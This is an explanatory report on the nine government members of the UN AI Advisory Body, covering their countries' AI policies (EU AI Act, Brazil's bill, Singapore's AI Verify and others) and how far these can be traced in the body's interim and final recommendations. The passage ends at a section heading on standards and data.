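# The government members of the UN AI Advisory Body and the report Governing AI for Humanity

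## The Advisory Body and its nine government members

United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 39 members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. The Advisory Body published an interim report that December and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The final report made seven recommendations. Governments have since acted on some of them, most visibly by creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both within the UN.

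Most of the members came from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. The nine government members held public office in their own countries when Guterres appointed them. There was one each from Brazil, Germany, Kenya, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Parts of what the Advisory Body proposed resemble those countries' own AI policies. It is much harder to establish whether the members caused this resemblance, because the body deliberated in private and its rules make the final text a poor guide to what any one member wanted.

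### Why Guterres set it up

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on technology. He returned to the idea in June 2023, as Owori (2023) reported in *Kenyan technology expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI*, after a year in which chatbots and image generators reached the general public. At the body's launch on 26 October 2023, he told reporters he had watched an app show him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak.

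Guterres's case for the body, in remarks the United Nations published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, was largely about who would benefit from AI. He said AI might let developing economies skip outdated technologies and might rescue the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. But a handful of companies and countries hold most of the expertise, and he feared that this would turn digital divides "into chasms". He also listed disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud, and declined to go into "doomsday scenarios". He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, on a shared understanding of the risks, and on opportunities and "enablers", meaning what a country needs to build or use AI, chiefly skilled people, computing power and data. The recommendations were to feed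 into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted on 22 September 2024.

The terms of reference, annexed to the final report, called for a first report by 31 December 2023 analysing the options for international governance. A second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency. The body had to avoid duplicating existing forums, use existing UN bodies where it could, and "fully respect" the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry. A small secretariat supported the work from the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Gill, and donors paid for it outside the UN's regular budget.

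### Selection and working method

Member states could nominate people, and anyone could answer a public call, the United Nations' *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which closed on 31 August 2023. The call allowed people to nominate themselves and expressly admitted "present and former government experts". A slide deck by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The UN's web page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, but the difference may only mean that some people were nominated more than once. Guterres chose the members himself, with a brief to balance gender, age, region and expertise. He selected 20 women and 18 men from 33 countries, plus Gill. The UN's membership lists do not show whether a government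 nominated its own official or the official applied alone, which would have been useful for judging influence.

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch. They met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December and published the interim report later that month, less than two months after starting. In 2024 they met in Geneva from 11 to 13 March and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. They also held more than 40 working-group meetings over the whole period. The final report came out nearly three weeks after its deadline and three days before the adoption of the Global Digital Compact.

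According to the United Nations' *Final Report* (2024), between its two reports the body held over 50 consultation sessions and 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as health, standards, and peace and security. More than 2,000 people took part, and more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions. The secretariat also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about AI risks.

Governments could also reach the drafters in other ways, whether or not they had a member on the body, which makes it harder to trace an idea to a particular member. The Advisory Body briefed member states in January, March and April 2024. Its list of engagements includes a consultation in Berlin, a G20 meeting in Brazil, an assembly in Riyadh and a session in Seoul, all in countries that had a government member. It also includes a visit to China by Gill's office and a presentation to the United States'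 National AI Advisory Committee.

### Who counts as a government member

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), issued on launch day, has the following offices for the nine.

| Member | Country | Office in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Carme Artigas (co-chair) | Spain | Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence |
| Omar Sultan Al Olama | United Arab Emirates | Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence |
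| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | Member of the Shura Council; also a university computer scientist |
| Estela Aranha | Brazil | Special Advisor to the Minister of Justice and Public Security |
| Anna Christmann | Germany | Aerospace Coordinator of the federal government |
| Haksoo Ko | South Korea | Chairman of the Personal Information Protection Commission |
| He Ruimin | Singapore | Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer |
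| Philip Thigo | Kenya | Adviser at the Government of Kenya |
| Jimena Viveros | Mexico | Chief of Staff and Head Legal Advisor to a Supreme Court justice |

These are very different jobs. Artigas, Al Olama and He ran national AI policy, or large parts of it. Ko headed a data-protection regulator, and Aranha worked on digital rights, including the regulation of AI. Christmann, whose title sounds remote from AI, was also the economy ministry's commissioner for start-ups and the digital economy and sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Al-Abdulkarim belonged to an assembly that advises the Saudi king, and had earlier advised the government on AI strategy. Viveros worked for a judge and specialized in autonomous weapons and international security. As a court lawyer, she had no particular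 reason to represent the Mexican executive's views on AI at a UN meeting.

Several other members had ties to governments without quite holding government office. Gill had been an Indian ambassador until 2018, but he was now a UN official, and the UN listed him without a country. Anna Abramova directed the AI centre at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, a state university that trains diplomats, and sat on Russia's national commission for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Ran Balicer was deputy head of Clalit, Israel's largest healthcare organisation, which is a health fund rather than a ministry. Arisa Ema, an academic in Tokyo, belonged to the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council.

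Seydina Moussa Ndiaye is the hardest member to classify. He taught at a Senegalese university, but he also helped the higher-education ministry with its digital plans and sat on the national digital council and the national cryptology commission. Thigo's position in October 2023 was not obviously more official than Ndiaye's. Owori describes Thigo as advising the Kenyan government on open government while running the Africa office of an American university's management school. The UN listed Thigo by his government role and Ndiaye by his university post, and the count of nine follows the UN's titles. Depending on how strictly "government member" is defined, the count could be as low as eight or reach ten or more.

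Neither the United States nor China had a serving government official among the members. The two Chinese members were professors who also sat on official committees. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences belonged to China's national committee on AI governance, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law was an expert member of a committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alondra Nelson, an American member, had left the White House, where she had been acting director of the science and technology office. James Manyika, a Google executive whom the UN listed under Zimbabwe, co-chaired the Advisory Body with Artigas. He was also vice-chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which later received a presentation of the body's work.

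Countries other than the two largest AI powers were also missing from the government members. The Advisory Body sampled seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only Germany had a government member. The nine therefore came mostly from countries with serious ambitions in AI but a smaller part in the existing initiatives. This context is relevant to their policies, which favour a broad international forum.

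### Changes of office during the work

Artigas was the only government member among the co-chairs and co-rapporteurs. The two rapporteurs, whose role in such a body is normally to put the text together, were the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, ended Artigas's term as secretary of state, but she continued as co-chair. She was therefore a Spanish official while the members wrote the interim report, and a private citizen during the nearly nine months of consultation and drafting that produced the seven recommendations.

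Aranha changed jobs inside the Brazilian government, apparently twice. On 30 October 2023, four days after the UN launch, a decree created a national secretariat for digital rights in the justice ministry, according to the Secretaria Nacional de Direitos Digitais' *Relatório de Gestão 2024*. The news site Amazonas Virtual named Aranha as its secretary while Flávio Dino was still minister. She held the post only briefly, since the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Currículo* for her successor, Lílian Cintra de Melo, lists Melo in the post from 2024. By 3 December 2024 Aranha was a special adviser in the Presidency of the Republic, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 51ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Direitos Humanos* (2024). That hearing took place after the final report, so it does not show whether she had moved to the Presidency while the body was still drafting.

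Thigo also rose in rank when President William Ruto nominated him as special envoy on technology in the first half of 2024. The Nation reported the nomination, one of several diplomatic appointments, in *Ezra Chiloba makes comeback as Ruto appoints diplomats*. Thigo still held the post when the United Nations published a short biography, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025). The Nation described him as "recently" a member of the Advisory Body, implying that he had left, but the final report still lists him as a member.

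Viveros left the Mexican Supreme Court, but it is unclear when. Her profile on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Jimena Viveros*, lists the court job as a past position and describes her as running a company, IQuilibriumAI. Her biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* (2024) lists both jobs as current.

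Christmann held her government post from 2022 to 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anna Christmann*, and so throughout the Advisory Body's work. The UN's later membership list shows Al Olama, Al-Abdulkarim, Ko and He with the same titles as in October 2023. This is only weak evidence that they stayed in office, because the list also shows Aranha and Thigo in their old jobs. On the available evidence, at most eight of the nine, and perhaps only seven, were still public officials when the final report appeared.

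### Two rules, and a test for influence

Guterres appointed all 39 members in a personal capacity, so they did not speak for their employers or governments and could not bind them. The final report repeats this and adds that its wording implies no endorsement by the members' institutions. Al Olama's name in the annex therefore does not commit the United Arab Emirates to anything.

The rule defines the formal status of a member's participation, but it cannot stop an official from thinking like one. At least one of the nine publicly described his role differently. Thigo told Nairobi News, in *Rachel Ruto's employee speaks after landing top UN Artificial Intelligence position*, that he was "thrilled and honored to represent Kenya as a leading technology nation". This may only be the pride of a new appointee, but it suggests that the distinction between expert and government representative was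 less clear in practice than in the terms of reference.

Under the other rule, members need not endorse every point in the final report. The report describes itself as a "majority consensus", and members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with it, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". A government member may therefore have argued unsuccessfully against a particular passage, and readers could not tell from this wording.

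From here on, this report treats a member's own account of the drafting as strong evidence of influence. If Ko wrote that a recommendation began as his proposal in a working group, that would be about the best evidence the public record could offer, though he might misremember or overstate his role. Such accounts might appear in the newspaper articles that the Advisory Body's slides list from after publication, by Ko, by Christmann (described as a report on her experience as the only German member) and by Artigas and Manyika together.

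First-hand testimony can still lack detail. In an interview on Artigas's last day in office, *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*, UN News asked her how such a mixed group had agreed on the interim report. She mentioned earlier initiatives by the G7, Britain and South Korea, and said that members were "aligned" on the benefits of AI and on avoiding a global divide, but she did not connect any passage with any member. Even a detailed account from her of the 2024 drafting would be evidence about Artigas and only indirectly about the Spanish government.

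A passage that matches a member's known position and appears in the final report but not the interim one is weak evidence of that member's influence. The passage was probably added between the two reports, but it could have come from any of the 38 other members or from the hundreds of submissions the body received in those months.

Similarity to a member's national policy does little alone to prove that the member influenced the report. By 2024 governments, companies and international organisations had adopted hundreds of AI guides and sets of principles, many of them hard to tell apart, so almost any country could find its own phrases in a UN report. Some of the similarity may also come from the body's original instructions. The terms of reference already required respect for national prerogatives and existing forums, and Guterres asked on launch day how the body might link the initiatives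 under way. The final report favours interoperability, meaning that different national rules can work together without being identical. Singapore or South Korea may well approve, but the members had received a similar instruction before their first meeting.

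## The AI policies of the members' countries

Some of the nine countries' best-known AI policies came after the Advisory Body's final report, which was published on 19 September 2024. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in the same month, and Kenya launched its first national AI strategy in March 2025. Government members could not have drawn on the finished versions of these policies, but they may have drawn on drafts, because an official who helped write one may know its contents years before any vote.

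Up to that date, the countries differed mostly in the policy tools they preferred. Spain, Germany and Brazil wanted binding law to protect people's rights, though Germany wanted much lighter regulation for the most advanced models. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia relied more on voluntary standards, testing and data-protection rules. Kenya's main concern was getting access to the technology.

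### Spain and the EU AI Act

Artigas's biggest task in the autumn of 2023 was negotiating the EU's AI Act. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, so Artigas led the Council's side in the talks, according to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024). The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the Council and the European Parliament reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, as ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported. That was also the second day of the Advisory Body's meeting in New York, so Artigas, who co-chaired the body, probably attended little of the meeting in person.

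The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Most systems carry no new obligations. Some, such as chatbots, must make clear that they are machines. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management and data quality. The Act bans the riskiest uses, including social scoring. It also bans sorting people biometrically by characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, the first ban listed in SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2023). Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models.

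The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, seven weeks before the final report, and its bans on certain AI practices took effect only in February 2025. The Advisory Body could therefore draw on the law's text and the debate over it, but not on experience of enforcing it.

It is less clear how far the Act shows what Artigas herself wanted, because she was negotiating for 27 governments and had to defend positions she may not have shared. She told ministers on 5 December 2023 that she had a "sufficiently concrete but also broad mandate from the member states", according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023). But she defended the result in a statement in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), describing it as a delicate balance between promoting innovation and fully respecting citizens' fundamental rights. A year later, she called the idea that the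 Act kills innovation an "absolute lie", Science|Business reported, and said its main purpose was to give citizens enough certainty to use AI widely. She made those remarks after the final report, but they are consistent with what she had said in office.

Artigas was responsible for Spain's national AI strategy and its Charter of Digital Rights, according to the United Nations. In August 2023 the Spanish government approved the statute of an AI supervisory agency, months before the EU agreed on a law for the agency to enforce.

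### Germany's exception for foundation models

Germany supported the AI Act as a whole but opposed Spain on foundation models, the large general models on which developers build chatbots and other products. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models that would at first carry no sanctions, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises their argument that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that at the end of the month Spain was still looking for a compromise that the three would accept.

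Critics thought the proposal would severely weaken the law. A post on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, attributed the proposal to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The post argued that codes without outside checks or penalties would amount to lofty declarations, and it cited a letter of concern that AI experts had sent to the German government on 28 November. The December deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models, and Germany accepted the text in February 2024.

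While the members were writing the interim report, the governments of two of them publicly disagreed over how to treat the most advanced AI. "Binding European rules" is too simple a description of what Christmann might have contributed.

It is also unclear how much she influenced the German position. The economy ministry, where she worked, led on the AI Act jointly with the justice ministry, but her brief was start-ups, the digital economy and aerospace. Her longer record on AI comes from the Bundestag, where she was the Greens' spokesperson on innovation and technology from 2017 to 2021 and sat on a commission of inquiry into AI. The United Nations describes her as having chaired that commission, but its chair was the Social Democrat Daniela Kolbe. Germany's 2018 AI strategy, updated in 2020, consisted largely of public investment in research and its transfer to industry.

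### Brazil's bill

Aranha helped draft Brazil's AI bill as one of 18 members of a commission of jurists, which the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up in February 2022. The commission heard more than 70 experts, received 102 written submissions and had Senate staff study the rules of more than 30 OECD countries. It delivered its draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco (2023) described this work in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, when he introduced the draft as a bill in May 2023, five months before the Advisory Body was formed.

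The bill has risk tiers like those in the AI Act. It would ban subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and certain kinds of social scoring by the state. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a court's permission. For 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, health care and border control, companies and public bodies would have to assess a system's impact and publish the conclusions. Anyone who supplied or operated a high-risk system would be liable for the damage it caused, even if they were not at fault. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infringement.

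The bill also gives rights to everyone an AI system affects. People could find out in advance that they were dealing with AI and get a free explanation of a decision on request, normally within 15 days. They could contest decisions with significant effects and ask for a human to review them. They would also have rights to privacy and to the correction of discriminatory bias.

Aranha explained this design to a Senate committee on 26 October 2023, a few hours before Guterres launched the Advisory Body. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she said that nearly everyone agrees on principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, but that it is difficult to turn them into obligations for the people who build and use AI. She said the EU could leave individual rights out of the AI Act because its data-protection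 law already contained many of them, while Brazil lacked some of those protections and had to create them in its AI law. As an example, she said that platform workers whose pay and dismissal depend on an algorithm should at least know how much they will earn for a job.

At the same hearing Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, a Brazilian institute for competition and trade law, pointed out that the bill's duties grow with risk but its rights apply in the same way to every system, and that nothing in the text explained how to adapt them. Aranha answered that the rights were general and that what they required in practice would depend on a system's impact. This is a reasonable principle, but it leaves a regulator or the courts to decide much of what the rights require. Pacheco's own explanatory note came closer to what Mattiuzzo wanted than she acknowledged, since it describes basic rights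 for all contexts and stronger ones, such as human intervention, where a decision has serious effects.

She also told the senators that courts in different countries interpret the same principle differently, giving freedom of expression in the United States, Europe and Brazil as an example. She still expected international standards, and said the new UN body might eventually lead to a global governance organ. She came closest of the nine members to arguing for an international institution in their known public remarks from that month.

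However, her bill is poor evidence of a separate Brazilian influence. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's note, called it largely inspired by European legislation. Senator Paulo Paim said much the same when he chaired a hearing in December 2024, according to the Senado Federal. The Brazilian and European texts are therefore not independent sources, and a passage on risk tiers in a UN text that matches both could come from Aranha, from Artigas or from anyone who had followed the EU negotiations.

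The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 after nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. On 1 October 2026 it was still before the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### The United Arab Emirates: govern the uses

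At a conference in Dubai on 11 and 12 October 2023, two weeks before his appointment, Al Olama called the global discussion on AI governance "a non-starter". He said "You cannot govern AI" and proposed governing "the use cases" instead. This account comes from *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, a press release by the Dubai Future Foundation, which organised the conference and where he was deputy managing director.

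Others shared Al Olama's distinction between the technology and its uses, even though his position sounds like the opposite of the European one. Germany, France and Italy made the same distinction a month later in their paper on foundation models. Aranha told the Brazilian senators that their bill regulated AI's effects on society and rights, not a technology. Even the AI Act's tiers mostly list uses. A sentence about governing uses in a UN report would therefore fit the positions of Al Olama, Aranha and the German government equally well.

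Governments differed mainly in what they did about harmful uses. Brazil and the EU were writing prohibitions, liability rules and fines. The UAE had no general AI law. Its main policy was a national strategy for 2031, which its cabinet adopted in 2019. The strategy aims to spread AI through government and the economy and to attract talent and companies. In July 2024 the UAE added a charter of principles, which, like the strategy, is not legally binding. Al Olama had been minister for AI since 2017, so he was more closely connected to his country's strategy than most of the nine were to theirs.

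In the same talk, the UAE minister also urged countries to reach a consensus on AI governance faster than they had on climate change. He wanted AI ethics to reflect the beliefs of different populations, as Gulf News reported in *Ethics around Artificial Intelligence should reflect diverse beliefs, UAE minister says*. His remarks suggest he favoured a global agreement that leaves a good deal of room for national values, but he did not say which uses of AI it should cover or who would enforce it.

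### Singapore: capacity and voluntary tests

Singapore launched its second National AI Strategy in December 2023, while the members were finishing the interim report. According to a 2026 update from the Government of Singapore, the strategy has ten "enablers", including talent, computing power, data and a trusted environment. In 2023 the government planned to set up AI centres in companies, make the public service more productive and renew the country's research programme. It also began to fund language models for Southeast Asia, whose many languages the leading models covered poorly.

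The word "enablers" is central to Singapore's strategy and was also part of the Advisory Body's work, but Ruimin He did not have to introduce the idea. Guterres had already used the word in his instructions on 26 October, before Singapore published the strategy. Ruimin He may have argued for particular enablers once the work began.

Singapore preferred voluntary governance tools. The best known is AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022 and released as open-source software in 2023. A company runs technical tests on its own system, for instance for robustness or unequal treatment of different groups, and fills in a checklist about how it manages the system. This produces a report that the company can show to customers. AI Verify sets no legal threshold, and a poor result carries no penalty. On 30 May 2024, the day after the Advisory Body ended its meeting in Singapore, the authorities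 published a voluntary governance framework for generative AI.

In July 2024 He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that policymakers should consult people from all walks of life before making rules, and should "humbly adopt a continual learning mindset". Caixin Global's *Everyone Should Have a Say in Making the Rules for AI* (2024) reported the speech. His advice suits a government that tests and revises before it legislates, though few officials anywhere would oppose consultation.

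### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

Ko ran South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces a binding law, so the country's approach was only partly voluntary. In August 2023 the commission announced how it would apply that law to AI. It would use principles where detailed rules did not fit, and answer developers' questions. Companies could agree safeguards with the commission before launching a service, and would avoid penalties if they kept to them. In March 2024 Koreans gained the right to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, or to ask for an explanation of one. In July the commission issued guidance on training AI with personal data from public sources.

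Aranha wanted rights like these for Brazil, but South Korea put them in its data-protection law. Ko's office gave him direct experience with the use of personal data, an important part of AI governance. South Korea's general AI law came in December 2024, after the report, and the science ministry was responsible for it, so it is weak evidence of Ko's views.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority issued its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. The seven principles include fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The document also sorts AI systems into risk levels, from little or no risk to unacceptable, rather like those in the EU's AI Act. The principles were voluntary, however, and the authority offered organisations guidance on following them, whereas the EU would impose fines for violations.

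Al-Abdulkarim did not work for the authority. Her United Nations biography says she led the national strategic direction on AI as a government adviser, but does not mention the 2023 principles. It also says she belonged to the expert group that prepared UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired that group, was also on the Advisory Body. If ethical language in the final report resembles the Saudi principles, it is at least as likely to have come from UNESCO, and Al-Abdulkarim could have drawn on her own work there.

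### Kenya: access first

Kenya had a data-protection law from 2019 but was still drafting its national AI strategy when the final report appeared. Thigo had a role in making the country's policy, as the minister responsible for information technology had recently appointed him to help reform the technology, broadcasting and telecommunications sectors, according to The Star's *Public Policy Expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* (2023).

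Thigo's statement on his appointment was mainly about development. He said that AI posed risks to human existence but could also help with food security, climate change, disease and poverty. He promised to work for safe AI that was in line with human rights and took account of the realities and aspirations of Kenya and Africa. Guterres had made a very similar case at the launch.

He was more specific in a 2025 interview with Rutkowska, a researcher at Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. He said that only 24% of people in Eastern Africa were online and that more than 600 million Africans had no electricity, so countries needed those basics before advanced AI. He said few countries could afford large computing centres, and it made no economic sense for every country to build one. He wanted neighbours to share them under rules that protected each country's data. Kenya, with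 clean energy and good broadband but too little domestic demand, could host one. He also asked for fairer finance and for lower prices for African businesses that use the leading models.

The interview is the fullest account of his views, but it dates from after the final report. By then he had spent a year discussing these subjects with 38 other members, and he may have learned some of the ideas from them. The short statement of October 2023 is better evidence of what he believed when he joined.

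### Viveros and Mexico

Mexico had no national AI policy for Viveros to represent. An outgoing government had published an AI strategy in 2018, but its successor did not continue it. Viveros specialized in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Mexican diplomats had supported a treaty on such weapons for years. If Viveros pressed for one, her position would have matched Mexico's foreign policy, but the foreign ministry was responsible for that policy, and she had her own professional reasons to care about the issue.

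The table below gives the members' offices in October 2023 and the policies that existed before the final report.

| Member | Office | Main policy and date | Preferred tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artigas | Secretary of state for AI, Spain | EU AI Act: deal December 2023, in force August 2024 | Law |
| Christmann | Aerospace coordinator, Germany | National AI strategy, 2018 and 2020; position on the AI Act, November 2023 | Law for uses, codes for foundation models, investment |
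| Aranha | Justice ministry adviser, Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, May 2023 | Law |
| Al Olama | Minister of state for AI, UAE | National strategy for 2031, adopted 2019 | Investment, voluntary principles |
| He | Chief AI officer, Singapore | AI Verify, 2022; second national strategy, December 2023 | Investment, voluntary testing |
| Ko | Head of the data-protection authority, South Korea | AI and personal data policy, August 2023; rights over automated decisions, March 2024 | Data rules |
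| Al-Abdulkarim | Shura Council member, Saudi Arabia | AI Ethics Principles, September 2023 | Voluntary standard |
| Thigo | Government adviser, Kenya | National AI strategy still in draft | Investment in access |
| Viveros | Supreme Court legal adviser, Mexico | No national AI policy in her charge | None at national level |

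## From the interim report to the seven recommendations

In December 2023 the members agreed on what international institutions for AI should do, but not on which institutions to create. The recommendations in the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) begin with five guiding principles:

1. AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
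2. It must serve the public interest.
3. It should develop together with the governance of data and with "data commons", meaning shared pools of data.
4. It must be universal and networked, and must involve companies, academics and civil society as well as governments.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

The interim report then set out seven functions, which the members ranked from soft ones, such as scientific assessment, to hard ones, such as making countries and companies comply with rules. They also listed 15 narrower tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. They thought scientific assessments could begin within 6 to 12 months, while enforcement, emergency response and verification would take 36 months. The United Nations press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial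 intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented the functions as tasks for "a potential institution".

Under the second principle, the members wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that states had to enforce binding norms. The passage is closer to Spain's position than to Germany's in their dispute over foundation models. Christmann may have disagreed with her government, lost the argument, or thought that a sentence about AI in general had little to do with that dispute.

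One of the 15 tasks was to rate AI models on a scale from "untenable" risk down to low or no risk. This scale resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, which Artigas was negotiating in the same weeks. But Brazil's bill and the Saudi ethics principles also had risk levels, and the members had studied the AI Act as one of nine existing initiatives, so any of them could have borrowed the scale. Whether or not Artigas introduced it, the scale is not among the seven recommendations.

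The interim report suggests a "techno-prudential model" for protecting global stability from AI, by analogy with the rules that protect the banking system. Ian Bremmer, a member without public office who later became a rapporteur, had used the same analogy to argue for "technoprudentialism" in *The AI Power Paradox*, an August 2023 Foreign Affairs article he wrote with the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The word was rare enough that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is hard to find anything as distinctive in either report that can be traced to a government member.

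### What became of the functions

The members turned the softer functions into proposals for institutions and held back most of the harder ones.

| Function in the interim report | Counterpart in the final report | What the members left out |
|---|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading | Scientific panel | Rating models by risk |
| Make different countries' rules work together | Policy dialogue | A global governance framework endorsed at the UN |
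| Harmonise standards and risk management | Standards exchange | Little |
| Help people develop and use AI across borders | Data framework, test environments | Liability and dispute-resolution schemes |
| Share data, computing power and talent | Capacity network, fund, data framework | Little |
| Monitor risks, report incidents, respond to emergencies | Voluntary sharing of incidents, special reports by the panel | Monitoring and emergency response |
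| Compliance and accountability | Discussion of a possible future agency | Verification and enforcement |

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attributed this choice to the feedback it received. States would first need treaty obligations that someone could verify or enforce, and nobody had yet made the case for such powers over "AI as a technology". That phrase recalls Al Olama's advice to govern the uses of AI rather than AI itself, though Aranha and the German government had drawn the same distinction. The feedback was more mixed than this explanation suggests, since some participants asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

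Liability schemes were in the interim report but not among the seven recommendations, so the strict liability in Aranha's bill has no counterpart there.

In one collective comment on their deliberations, the members wrote that they had sometimes hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to do both. They chose what was feasible for monitoring and enforcement. They said they had kept in mind what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

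### Seven countries and 118

The final report's main argument for a larger UN role is that other forums leave out most of the world. The members examined seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
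- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement from the second (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

The seven countries party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could have been party to all of them, because one was a G7 statement. The 118 countries party to none are more informative. They include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group. The sample deliberately left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it shows only that these countries were missing from selective groups, not that they were missing from all international work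 on AI.

Of the government members' nine countries, only Germany was among the seven, and none was among the 118. Mexico had endorsed the Seoul statement, and the other eight had signed the Bletchley Declaration. All nine therefore already had some access to the discussions, so the strongest argument for a UN forum concerned other countries.

### The scientific panel and the policy dialogue

The first recommendation was a scientific panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts, serving in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. States could nominate people, and experts could nominate themselves. The panel would review existing research rather than conduct its own. Each year it would report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and on where scientists agreed. It would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for the development goals, and special reports when new risks emerged.

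This idea was already in the interim report, which proposed assessments "say every six months" on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Before the Advisory Body existed, Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC in 2018, and Bremmer and Suleyman had called for a similar body in their article. Artigas described the panel as one of the most important recommendations in PBS's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024), an interview from the day after publication. She did not say that the idea was hers, and given these earlier proposals, no government member needed to introduce it.

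The second recommendation was a twice-yearly policy dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. States could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle. The aim was interoperability, and the members called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable".

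Artigas gave the best first-hand account of the thinking behind this. She told PBS that Europe had solved the problem of regulation in its own way, but "it doesn't need to work for everyone". She wanted countries to agree at least that AI should serve the common good and respect the UN Charter, international law and human rights. Her comments are good evidence that she was not trying to spread the AI Act through the UN, at least by the time the body had finished.

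However, her minimum is close to the fifth guiding principle, which had the strongest support in the consultations from every group, including governments and companies. Governments without a member on the body could make the same case directly. The United States, in feedback that accompanies the interim report on the Digital Watch site, urged the body to build on a March 2024 General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The final report cites that resolution in its discussion of the fifth principle. Nearly everyone, not only Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, had good reason to like a dialogue that left national rules alone.

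### Standards and data

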